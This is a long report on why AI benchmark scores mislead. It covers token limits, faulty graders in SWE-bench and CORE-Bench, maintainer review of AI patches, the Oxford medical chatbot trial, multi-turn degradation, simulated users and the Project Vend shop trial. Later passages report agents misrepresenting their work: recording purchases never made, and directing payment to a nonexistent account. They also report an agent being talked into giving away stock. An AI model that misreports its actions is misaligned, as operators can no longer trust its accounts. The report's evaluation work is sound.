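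A token limit affects long tasks most. AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task grew roughly as the time a skilled person would take, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. So a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. Under a fixed limit, agents run out of tokens on the longest tasks first, which makes them look unable to do those tasks.

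The token limit has a large effect on the time horizon, a popular measure of the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability. On AISI's hacking tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' 80% time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The trend in time horizons for models from the past year was also about 60% steeper with the larger limit, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens.

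More tokens don't always help. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a score may stop rising because of a cap on the number of turns or a timeout, rather than because the model has reached its limit.

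The scaffold can make as much difference as the budget. In late 2025 the team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard tested Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench with the team's standard scaffold and reported 42%. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic then told the team that the model did far better in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. The team tried it and got 78%. Giving every model the same scaffold doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because a scaffold can suit one model better than another. The older Opus 4.1 did almost 10 points better in the team's scaffold than in Claude Code.

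Carlini also found faults in the grading. CORE-Bench accepted any answer within a range estimated from three runs of each task. On some tasks all three runs gave identical results, so even a tiny rounding difference counted as an error. Other tasks had several valid readings, and the grader accepted only one. After the CORE-Bench team corrected these faults and dropped one impossible task, the score rose from 78% to 95%. Nobody had noticed the faults when the best agents scored about 20%, because few attempts were good enough to be wrongly rejected.

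SWE-bench Verified had faulty graders as well. One task was to change a program that draws diagrams of code so that the diagrams showed the types programmers had written down. The tests loaded a function called get_annotation, a name that appeared in the human fix but not in the task. A model that solved the problem but gave its function another name would fail. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Because OpenAI chose tasks with many failures, that percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But 82 tasks are 16% of the full 500, so if no model could legitimately pass them, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

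Faulty tests can lower a benchmark score and leaked answers can raise it, but the two errors don't simply cancel out. A model that remembers the name get_annotation from a leaked answer can pass a test that a better programmer fails for not using that name.

### Average and best achievable performance

The same benchmark score can overstate a model's average performance and understate its best achievable performance. Average performance is how well the model does over many tasks and attempts under stated conditions. Best achievable performance is what it can do with enough computing power, good tools, repeated attempts and help with incidental obstacles. A company that wants an agent to handle refunds needs to know the average. A government agency worried that criminals could use a model to break into a network needs to know something closer to the best, because attackers can keep trying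 and need to succeed only once.

Suppose an agent solves a task in 30% of attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

and the chance that five attempts in a row all succeed is

0.3⁵ ≈ 0.002.

So the same agent looks excellent to someone who needs one success and useless to someone who needs five in a row. The 97% chance of at least one success in ten attempts is useful only if someone can tell which attempt worked. A program can check a mathematical proof in Lean, but a manager who wants a good market report would have to read all ten.

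Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks are poorly suited to finding the best performance a model can achieve. Testers who run hundreds of tasks can't spend much on each or have a person standing by to solve CAPTCHAs. A large set of tasks is useful for measuring average performance, but someone who wants to know whether a model can do a task at all may learn more by spending the same money on a few attempts.

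### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks. It later audited SWE-Bench Pro, where the best models had gone from passing 23.3% of the 731 public tasks to passing 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation.

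The audit began with an automatic filter that checked each task's instructions, tests and model attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 in two ways. In the first, AI agents examined each task several times, with access to the code and the ability to run the tests, and a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. In this review, 200 tasks were judged broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five experienced software engineers reviewed each task, forming their own opinions before looking at the filter's analysis, and OpenAI sent disagreements for further review. The engineers judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%.

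| Fault | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Tests insist on details that the task never specified | Too low |
| The task leaves out requirements that the tests check | Too low |
| The task points the model towards the wrong behaviour | Too low |
| The tests check too little of the requested feature | Too high |

The engineers and the agents disagreed most about tests that check too little. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents. Neither group looked at the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the audit could have missed faults there.

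If the 30% estimate is right, broken tasks can raise scores as well as lower them. A model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score 70%, but the best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. It could have done so because the tests were weak, because it made a lucky guess about an unstated requirement, or because it had memorized the original fix.

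The rise in scores still reflects some real improvement. Even if the best model at the start had passed none of the broken tasks and the best model at the end had passed them all, those tasks would account for only 30 of the 57 points gained. The other 27 would have to come from sound tasks. This assumes that OpenAI's estimate is right and that the models hadn't memorised answers to the sound tasks. OpenAI had found fewer and milder signs of memorisation in SWE-Bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified.

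OpenAI blames many of the faults on how both benchmarks were built. Programmers wrote the original reports and tests for one another, often in the middle of a long discussion, and never meant them as self-contained questions for testing models. OpenAI wants experienced developers to write new tasks for that purpose.

### METR's first study: 18 tasks

Even if the tests were repaired, a program could pass them and still not be good enough to use. METR studied this in August 2025, after an earlier trial in which experienced programmers had worked more slowly with AI tools. METR's *Research Update* describes 18 tasks from two large public projects. The projects' own programmers had taken an average of 1.3 hours on each task. One task was to write a function that cuts out part of a text without splitting an emoji.

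METR gave the tasks to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a basic scaffold and ran the original programmers' tests on the results. The agent passed in 38% of its attempts (± 19 percentage points). METR's staff read 15 of its patches in full and judged that none could be merged without changes.

| Problem | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
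| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting and similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Passing the tests showed that a patch's main function usually worked, but showed little about the rest of the job. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a patch that had passed, about a third of the time the whole job had taken. This suggests that the agent had done a good part of the work on the 38% that passed and could still be useful to an employer, even though none of its patches were mergeable.

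The study was very small, with only 15 patches, 4 of which passed the tests. If half of all patches that pass were mergeable, a sample of four would still contain no mergeable ones about 6% of the time. The reviewers worked for METR and hadn't written the original code, and METR called the time estimates very rough. Both projects have hundreds of contributors and strict standards, so a small private project might have accepted the same patches.

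### METR's second study: 296 patches

In March, METR (2026) addressed several of these weaknesses in a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. It recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest). They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, covering 95 tasks. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before. It didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch, though they may sometimes have guessed from the style or recognised an old one.

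Almost all the AI patches had passed the benchmark's tests. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any failing patch, and checked this with 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks. It found only one task on which a good patch had failed.

The maintainers accepted just 68% of the human patches, even though every one of them was already part of the official code. Reviewers differ in taste, and a patch that satisfied one maintainer a few years ago may not satisfy another today. If they reject so much good human work, some of their rejections of AI patches are probably noise as well. METR corrected for this by dividing:

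corrected acceptance rate = raw acceptance rate ÷ 0.68

Suppose the maintainers accept a model's patches on 34% of the tasks. They accepted 68% of the human patches, so the corrected rate, which estimates how often the model produced mergeable work, is 0.34 ÷ 0.68, or 50%. This assumes they accept the same share of the model's mergeable patches. The test results needed no correction because every human patch passed the tests.

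The average test score was 34.9 percentage points higher than the acceptance rate before the correction, and 24.2 points higher after it, with a standard error of 2.7. These figures imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, while the maintainers accepted their work on about 23%, or 33% after the correction. According to METR's summary, maintainers would refuse roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

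The correction assumes that the maintainers were wrong to reject 32% of the human patches. If some of those patches do fall short of today's standards, the correction favors the models too much. It also ignores bad patches that the maintainers accepted by mistake. The true gap could be somewhat larger than 24 points, and noise alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches had poor code quality, such as being long-winded or not matching the project's style. Others broke unrelated code, or passed the tests without properly fixing the reported fault. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also judged more of its passing patches to be functionally wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality. GPT-5 had much worse code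 quality than the Anthropic models.

Maintainers' pickiness about style doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. METR also asked them how close each patch was to being mergeable, and recalculated the results by counting any patch above 80% as a success. About 85% of the human patches met that threshold, but the models' scores were still roughly half their test scores.

The gap varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn and 23 for Sphinx to 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had only one reviewer, so it is unclear whether pytest has higher standards or just had a stricter maintainer.

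METR also converted the results into time horizons, here the length of task at which a model succeeds half of the time.

| Model | Time horizon by the tests | Time horizon by the maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

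The individual numbers are uncertain because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length and METR had to extrapolate beyond them. But the maintainers' figures are lower for every model, and METR estimates that they are lower by a factor of about seven for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

There is much less evidence on whether the gap is growing. The acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score, but the standard error was 5.5, so the difference could easily be due to chance. When METR left out GPT-5, which was not the best model on the benchmark when it was released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the gap narrowed over time. METR called the evidence for a growing gap suggestive at most, and five models are too few to establish a trend.

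METR did not present the gap as a limit on what the models could do. Each model had one attempt and got no feedback. A human contributor would normally read the maintainer's comments and revise the patch. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style. But the study favoured the models in one respect, because METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which had been the most common problem in the passing patches of 2025.

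The models were also old by the time the study came out; the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR had taken the patches from earlier runs by the research group Epoch AI. In February 2026 Epoch improved its scaffold and raised its token limits, and scores rose significantly, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. METR guessed that a better setup would raise test scores and acceptance rates about equally, but hadn't tested this.

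### Evidence from newer models

The closest counterpart for 2026 models is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that maintainers of 36 public projects wrote, spending more than 40 hours on each. The maintainers also listed what would make them refuse a patch. Programs and AI graders check each patch against those criteria, and a patch that fails any essential one scores zero. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best results in June 2026, with 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks.

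These scores can't be compared directly with METR's, because the tasks are harder and no maintainer read the patches blind. The criteria are also demanding. One task was to send every warning in a program through a new function. For warnings several lines long, Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The user would see the same text, but the patch failed because a later change to the function would affect only the first line. Many maintainers would object to that, but others might merge the patch and fix it themselves.

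SlopCodeBench, another recent benchmark, has agents extend their own earlier code in stages. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra passed the core tests at 69% of the stages and Claude Opus 5.5 at 74%. A stricter measure, as Orlanski defines it, counts a stage only if the agent passes all of its tests, even if it failed earlier stages. On that measure the two models scored 32% and 30%, and on the leaderboard's strictest measure they scored 16% and 14%. Even with late-2026 models, then, a score can fall by more than half when the tests become more thorough. All of these checks are automatic, so they don't measure what a maintainer would think of the code.

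Researchers can also look at what happens to agents' patches in real projects, but merge rates can be a misleading measure of quality because people can often merge their own work and agents rarely do. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied pull requests meant to make software faster, and found that projects merged 41% of those from agents and 80% of those from people. The rates for merges by someone other than the author were 39% for agents and 35% for people.

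A merge isn't proof of good work either. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 agent pull requests after projects merged them. The odds that one later needed a fix were 1.62 times those for human work in the same projects. When merged, the patches that would need fixing looked almost the same as the rest. Maintainers catch many faults that tests miss, but some appear only once people use the code.

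## What changes when people take part in the task?

The maintainers who reviewed AI patches knew what a good patch looks like. Someone who asks a chatbot about stomach pain usually doesn't know which details matter, and may not recognise the right answer among several. The outcome depends on what the person tells the model, how the model replies and what the person does with the reply, but most benchmarks test only the reply.

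### The Oxford trial of medical self-assessment

A randomised trial at the University of Oxford, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, measured how much it matters when people take part in the task. The trial had 1,298 online participants, selected to match the demographics of UK adults (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*). Andrew Bean led both the trial and the review of 445 benchmarks.

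Doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday medical situations, and for each one a team of doctors agreed unanimously on the relevant conditions and the right course of action. VentureBeat's *Just add humans* describes one about a 20-year-old engineering student who gets a crippling headache on a night out. It hurts him to look down, which is an important clue. He also drinks regularly, shares a flat with six friends and has just finished stressful exams, but these details are distractions. He has a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, and needs emergency care.

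The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each used a different AI model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used their usual methods, such as an internet search, their own experience or the National Health Service website, according to The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods*. Participants had to say what the condition might be and what to do about it, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

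| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of the models | at most 34.5% | at most 44.2% |
| Control group | 47.0% | about 43% |

The scores for the individual models are from The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*. On average, the models alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time.

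Participants who used a chatbot were at least 12.5 percentage points worse at naming a condition than the control group, and about equally good at deciding what to do. The chatbots didn't help these participants, even though the models could give most of the correct answers. A benchmark couldn't have shown this, however good its questions were, because it has no comparison group of people working without the model.

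### Where the right answers went

The researchers kept the conversations, so they could see where things went wrong. At least one relevant condition came up in 65% to 73% of them, according to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*. The figure for GPT-4o was 65.7%, about 29 points below the 94.7% it scored when given the full scenario. Participants' final answers scored at least another 31 points lower. This breakdown of the loss is approximate, because chatting with a patient is a different task from answering a direct question about a written case.

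Much of the first loss came from missing information. According to Nature Asia's *Medicine* (2026), researchers who read 30 conversations by hand found that participants often gave incomplete or incorrect details, and that the models sometimes gave misleading or wrong information. One participant, whose scenario described gallstones, told Command R+ about severe stomach pains that lasted up to an hour, caused vomiting and seemed to follow a takeaway, but didn't mention where the pain was or how often it came. Command R+ suggested indigestion, and the participant gave that as the answer.

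Diagnosis depends largely on getting the right facts from the patient, which doctors do by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which doctors reached the eventual diagnosis for 66 after only reading the referral letter and taking the patient's history. When the researchers gave a model the full scenario, they had already gathered those facts for it.

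The models' advice also changed with small differences in wording. GPT-4o treated nearly identical symptoms as an emergency in one conversation and a minor headache in another.

The second loss came from how people used the replies. The models suggested 2.2 possible conditions on average. Participants settled on about 1.33, and only about a third of those were right. Blackburn (2025), in *Bot-ched advice*, reports that a model would often suggest the right condition during a chat, but the participant had dropped it by the end. Participants don't deserve all the blame for this, because a reply that lists a correct condition next to a wrong one is only useful to someone who can tell them apart.

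### Did the exam scores predict any of this?

The Oxford team compared the results with the models' scores on MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions. In 26 of 30 comparisons, the models did better on the exam questions than people did with the models. In some comparisons, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. Part of that difference is due to the format, since it is easier to pick a condition from a list than to name one. But the models also had to name conditions when they worked alone and still scored 94.9%, so the format can't explain most of the gap.

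Ute Schmid, a professor at the University of Bamberg, told heise online that it was somewhat misleading to say the models did better "alone", because people with expertise had probably written the questions. This is a fair point, since the 94.9% measures a model working with a well-informed user. But her point doesn't make the exam score a better predictor of what happens with most patients, who aren't well informed.

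The trial has other limits. Participants acted out an illness from a script, and someone who is really ill might describe it better or worse. They also used the models without the instructions that developers give commercial chatbots, and those instructions can lead a chatbot to ask more questions.

The three models were also old, dating from 2024, and none was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. The trial's percentages are therefore a poor guide to how people would do with a chatbot today. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites an evaluation of a more recent product, ChatGPT Health. In more than half of the emergency cases, ChatGPT Health advised getting seen within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. In borderline cases, the odds of its advice changing were 11.7 times as high if family or friends had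 played down the symptoms (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). Both are faults in the advice itself, separate from whether people understand or follow it.

### One instruction, several messages

Some of the Oxford participants never mentioned the important facts. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested what happens when the user supplies all the information, but a little at a time.

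"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" uses 600 instructions from existing benchmarks, each split into pieces. In one problem from GSM8K, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to reach 60. He gains 12 an hour, so it takes 5 hours. In the split version, the first message only asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages give his speed, his target and the melting. A model that answers before it is told about the melting will say 3 hours, and may then have trouble revising that answer.

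A second model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. It chose which piece to reveal next based on the conversation so far, and rephrased it. Laban and Hayashi tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and summarising documents. They ran each instruction ten times in each of three forms: whole, split over several messages, and as a list of all the pieces in a single message.

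Every model did worse on every task when the instruction was split across messages. Scores fell by an average of 39% relative to those for the whole instruction, which would take a model from 90 to about 55. When the pieces were listed in one message, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording did little harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models at the time, fell from 90.2% to 64.3% on the mathematics problems and from 97.8% to 36.3% on tasks that required calling software functions.

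The ten runs also made it possible to separate ability from consistency. For each instruction, Laban and Hayashi defined

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Splitting the instruction lowered aptitude by 16% on average but raised unreliability by 112%. Scores for the same instruction differed by about 50 points between a good run and a bad run. The models could still do most of the tasks on a good run, but someone having a single conversation gets something closer to average performance than to the best achievable.

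Laban and Hayashi traced the problem to the models' tendency to answer too early, guess the missing details, and then rely too much on their own wrong answers. The models also wrote long replies, which left more room for assumptions. In a smaller experiment with two models, splitting an instruction into two messages was enough to cause the problem.

Repeating earlier facts only partly made up for splitting an instruction across several messages. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0% with the whole instruction in one message and 59.1% with the split version. Its score rose to 65.3% when every message repeated all the earlier facts, and to 76.6% when a final message restated everything.

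Real users might see a larger or smaller fall. Laban and Hayashi think their figures probably underestimate it, because the simulated user always supplied all the facts eventually and never changed its mind. But it also revealed at most one fact per message, which is slower than many people would be, and a person who spots a wrong assumption can say so.

### Do newer models still get lost?

Laban's team repeated the test in 2026 with models from GPT-5 onwards. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the drop in accuracy had shrunk from 39% to 33%. The biggest improvement was in Python programming, where some models lost only 10% to 20%.

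Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran the same kind of test on five models that September. All five still did worse with split instructions, with losses ranging from 13.7 points out of 100 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 22.4 for Qwen3-14B, a small open model. These are absolute losses, so they can't be compared directly with the 33%. Grok 4.5 scored highest with whole instructions but lost 16.4 points when they were split, more than Luna did, so a ranking based on complete questions may not hold in conversation.

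Li and colleagues also checked how much of the damage came from the models' own earlier replies. They replaced each of those replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model answer the final message again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, 303 of 595 failed conversations then succeeded, but 195 of 1,329 successful ones failed. Some of those changes would have happened with any second attempt, though on 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, replacing the replies worked much better than just trying again. The average gain across all the models and tasks was only 2.7 points. Earlier replies can mislead a model, but they also contain useful work, especially in coding, where replacing them made the results worse.

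Training may be able to recover much of the performance that models lose when an instruction is split across turns. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained small models to respond to a split instruction as they would to the whole one, which restored them to 92% to 100% of their original performance. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also argues that models fail because they misread what the user wants, not because they lack the ability to do the task. If so, a low score in conversation reflects how a model tends to respond more than what it can do, but the user still gets a poor answer.

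### Simulated users

Laban and Hayashi could run more than 200,000 conversations for about $5,000 because no people took part. Many interactive benchmarks, including the customer service benchmark τ-bench, save money in the same way. The tester prompts a model to play the user, giving it a role, a goal, some facts and usually some rules about how to talk. Developers also use simulated users in training, as *UserProxyBench* (2026) notes, so a simulator's quirks can influence how an agent learns to behave as well as how it scores.

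The Oxford team also tested simulated patients by telling a model to play a patient, use lay language and keep its messages short, without drawing on medical knowledge or inventing symptoms. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, compared with at most 34.5% for people. This was closer to the human result than the 94.9% the models scored on their own, but still at least 26 points too high. Salisbury (2026), in *AI medical chatbots*, compares the problem to a drug that works in a test tube but not in a patient.

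In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 user simulators work through the same 165 τ-bench customer-service tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time.

Simulated customers are easier to serve than real ones. They tend to open with a full name, an email address and an order number, whereas a real customer may just ask for help with a return. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's messages, and 49% were polite, compared with 15.3%. Real customers also got annoyed and complained about fees, while simulators often suggested another approach. An agent that handles vague or irritated customers badly could therefore do well in the simulated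 test.

Using a stronger model doesn't reliably solve this. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Naous and colleagues, which found that better assistants don't make better simulated users. When Zhou and colleagues prompted GPT-5-mini to imitate the human habits they had observed, some of its behaviour became more realistic, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index. They also tested four models that other researchers had trained to act like users or other people, and the agent succeeded less often with these models than with real people. They attribute this to trouble following complex instructions.

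An agent's score also depends on which model simulates the user. In Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues' *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the same agent succeeded on 67.0% of τ-bench's retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. Readers could easily mistake a gap that size for a difference between two agents.

Seshadri and colleagues also gave 18 of these tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They had chosen tasks on which the agent's success rates with simulated users were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, averaging 50%. With American participants, the average was 45.2%. The averages are close, but the errors on groups of tasks were larger and partly cancelled out. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with simulated users, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded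 60% of the time with simulated users.

The result for the hardest tasks is partly due to chance. Seshadri and colleagues rated each task's difficulty from five runs, and an agent with a true success rate of 20% will fail all five about a third of the time. Some of those tasks were probably easier than they looked. The exact errors are also uncertain because there were only three tasks at each difficulty level.

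The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The simulated results were also less accurate for the second group, with an average error of 20.3 points compared with 11.7. A developer who tested only with simulated users could not have noticed that the agent served some customers worse than others.

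### Harms that build up over time

All of these studies end after a few conversations at most, but some possible harms take much longer to develop. Suppose someone who has fallen out with a friend talks about it every evening with an AI companion. Each reply is kind and sensible, but after three months the person talks mostly to the companion and has stopped calling the friend. A safety test that checks replies one at a time would find nothing wrong. Dependence, manipulation and the gradual loss of a skill could all develop this way.

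Adding more questions to a conventional safety test wouldn't help much, because the harm is the effect on the person. A program can detect an insult or bomb-making instructions from the text alone, but the text of a persuasive reply doesn't show whether the user believed it. The same reply may also affect a lonely teenager and a confident adult differently.

One way to study how people affect a task is to start with what the user wants and how they work with the model, because handing over a whole task carries different risks from writing something together or chatting for company. The researcher then proposes a chain of cause and effect to test. For example, flattering replies might lead people to trust a model more, check its advice less and make worse decisions. An experiment could randomly assign participants to a flattering or neutral version of the model, then measure their beliefs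 and decisions over several weeks.

Conversation logs are an alternative that shows how people really behave, and there are enough of them to reveal rare problems. Researchers have combined millions of ChatGPT conversations with repeated surveys of users to study emotional well-being. But it is hard to separate cause from effect using logs. If heavy users of an AI companion are lonelier than other people, the companion may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have been more likely to use it.

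An experiment avoids that problem, but it would be wrong to try to make people dependent on a chatbot just to test whether it can happen. Simulated users are a safer way to study children or emotional attachment, but researchers can observe only what the model does, since a simulated person can't be harmed. Combining the two methods may be the most practical approach. Once an experiment with people has linked a pattern in a model's replies to a particular effect, testers can check new models for that pattern cheaply and automatically.

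Tests of single replies would probably miss these harms, but only long studies of real users could establish how common or serious the harms are.

### What human studies cost, and what they mix together

Laban and Hayashi's simulated conversations cost about 2.5 cents each. Seshadri and colleagues expected participants to need 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks. At a wage of $12 an hour, each conversation would cost nearly $2, not counting the researchers' time.

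Studies with people can also require large samples. If people name the right condition 34% of the time with one model and 40% with another, a study needs roughly 1,000 independent answers per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Comparing ten versions of a chatbot would take about 10,000 answers. Recruitment, analysis and publication also take time. The models in the Oxford trial were about two years old when it appeared in a journal.

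A human study also measures several things at once, because the result depends on the model, the instructions it was given, the app's design, and how much the participants know about medicine and chatbots. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, so the Oxford trial can support the conclusion that its chatbots didn't help. It can't show whether a better model, a better interface or ten minutes of user training would have changed the result most. Laban and Hayashi's experiment is much less realistic, but it isolates one cause, because the model gets the same facts in both versions and only the timing differs.

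Zhou and colleagues recommend using both simulated users and people. Testers can compare agents broadly with simulated users, then have people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers each subject and includes easy and hard cases. They should report whether the ranking of the agents stays the same. A stable ranking may be enough for a developer choosing between two agents, even if every simulated score is 15 points too high. A health service deciding whether to offer a chatbot at all needs to know how patients do with and without it, and so far only trials with people have measured that.

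## What can a single long, real-world trial show?

Researchers studying a medical chatbot can collect a thousand answers because each conversation lasts a few minutes. But when a task takes an agent a week and costs thousands of dollars, evaluators can usually afford only one or two runs, so they study each in detail. In three well-known trials of this kind, agents ran a shop, published an app and did AI research.

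### Project Vend

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put an agent in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Andon Labs had already built Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine business. The two companies wanted to see how an agent would handle real customers.

The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payments. Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers' messages on the office Slack. It could search the web and keep notes, and it emailed people at Andon Labs when the shop needed restocking. Claudius found good suppliers and refused orders for dangerous items, but Anthropic said it wouldn't hire Claudius because it made too many mistakes.

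The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, it bought a batch of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It also gave a discount to Anthropic employees, who were almost its only customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claudius announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

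The strangest episode began on 31 March, when Claudius described a conversation about restocking with a woman at Andon Labs who didn't exist. The next morning it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It returned to normal after noticing that it was April Fool's Day and recording an imaginary meeting in which Anthropic's security team told it that someone had made it believe it was human as a joke. Anthropic couldn't work out what had triggered the episode. A benchmark would probably have missed this behaviour because nobody would have thought to test for it. But a single episode shows that such behaviour is possible, not how common it is.

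The second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), went much better. Claudius now ran on newer models (Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5), could see what each item had cost, and could collect payment before ordering. An agent called Seymour Cash managed it, and another agent designed T-shirts and other merchandise. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

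It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from the better models, because the tools, the instructions and the number of agents all changed over the same months. The customers, Anthropic's staff, also grew tired of haggling. Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was making Claudius look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The boss may not have helped at all. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. To separate these effects, Anthropic would have had to run the old model with the new tools, or the new model without a boss, for long enough to compare profits.

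Claudius also remained easy to mislead, which a graph of profits from friendly customers would not have shown. It was ready to sign a contract for onions at a price fixed months in advance, until an employee mentioned a 1958 law that bans such contracts in the United States. It offered another employee a job guarding the fridge for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. When Anthropic let Wall Street Journal journalists try the system, they talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

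By June 2026 Lukas Petersson, the head of Andon Labs, was saying he didn't think people could run the office vending machine much better than the AI did, though he has an obvious interest in that conclusion. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, also reports a test in which about 25 journalists at Fortune sent requests to another Andon Labs agent. It refused to buy firearms, even when a journalist forged a letter to make a request look official. But it lost track of several orders, recorded some items as bought when they weren't, and then ordered everything the night before the deadline. The goods arrived just in time. Petersson said the agent works well on one task but struggles with a hundred at once.

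Andon Labs has since moved on to a full-sized shop. It signed a three-year lease in San Francisco and gave $100,000 to an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude and is unrelated to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The agent hired human staff, and in August 2026 it dismissed one who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had lost track of the attendance policy it had written.

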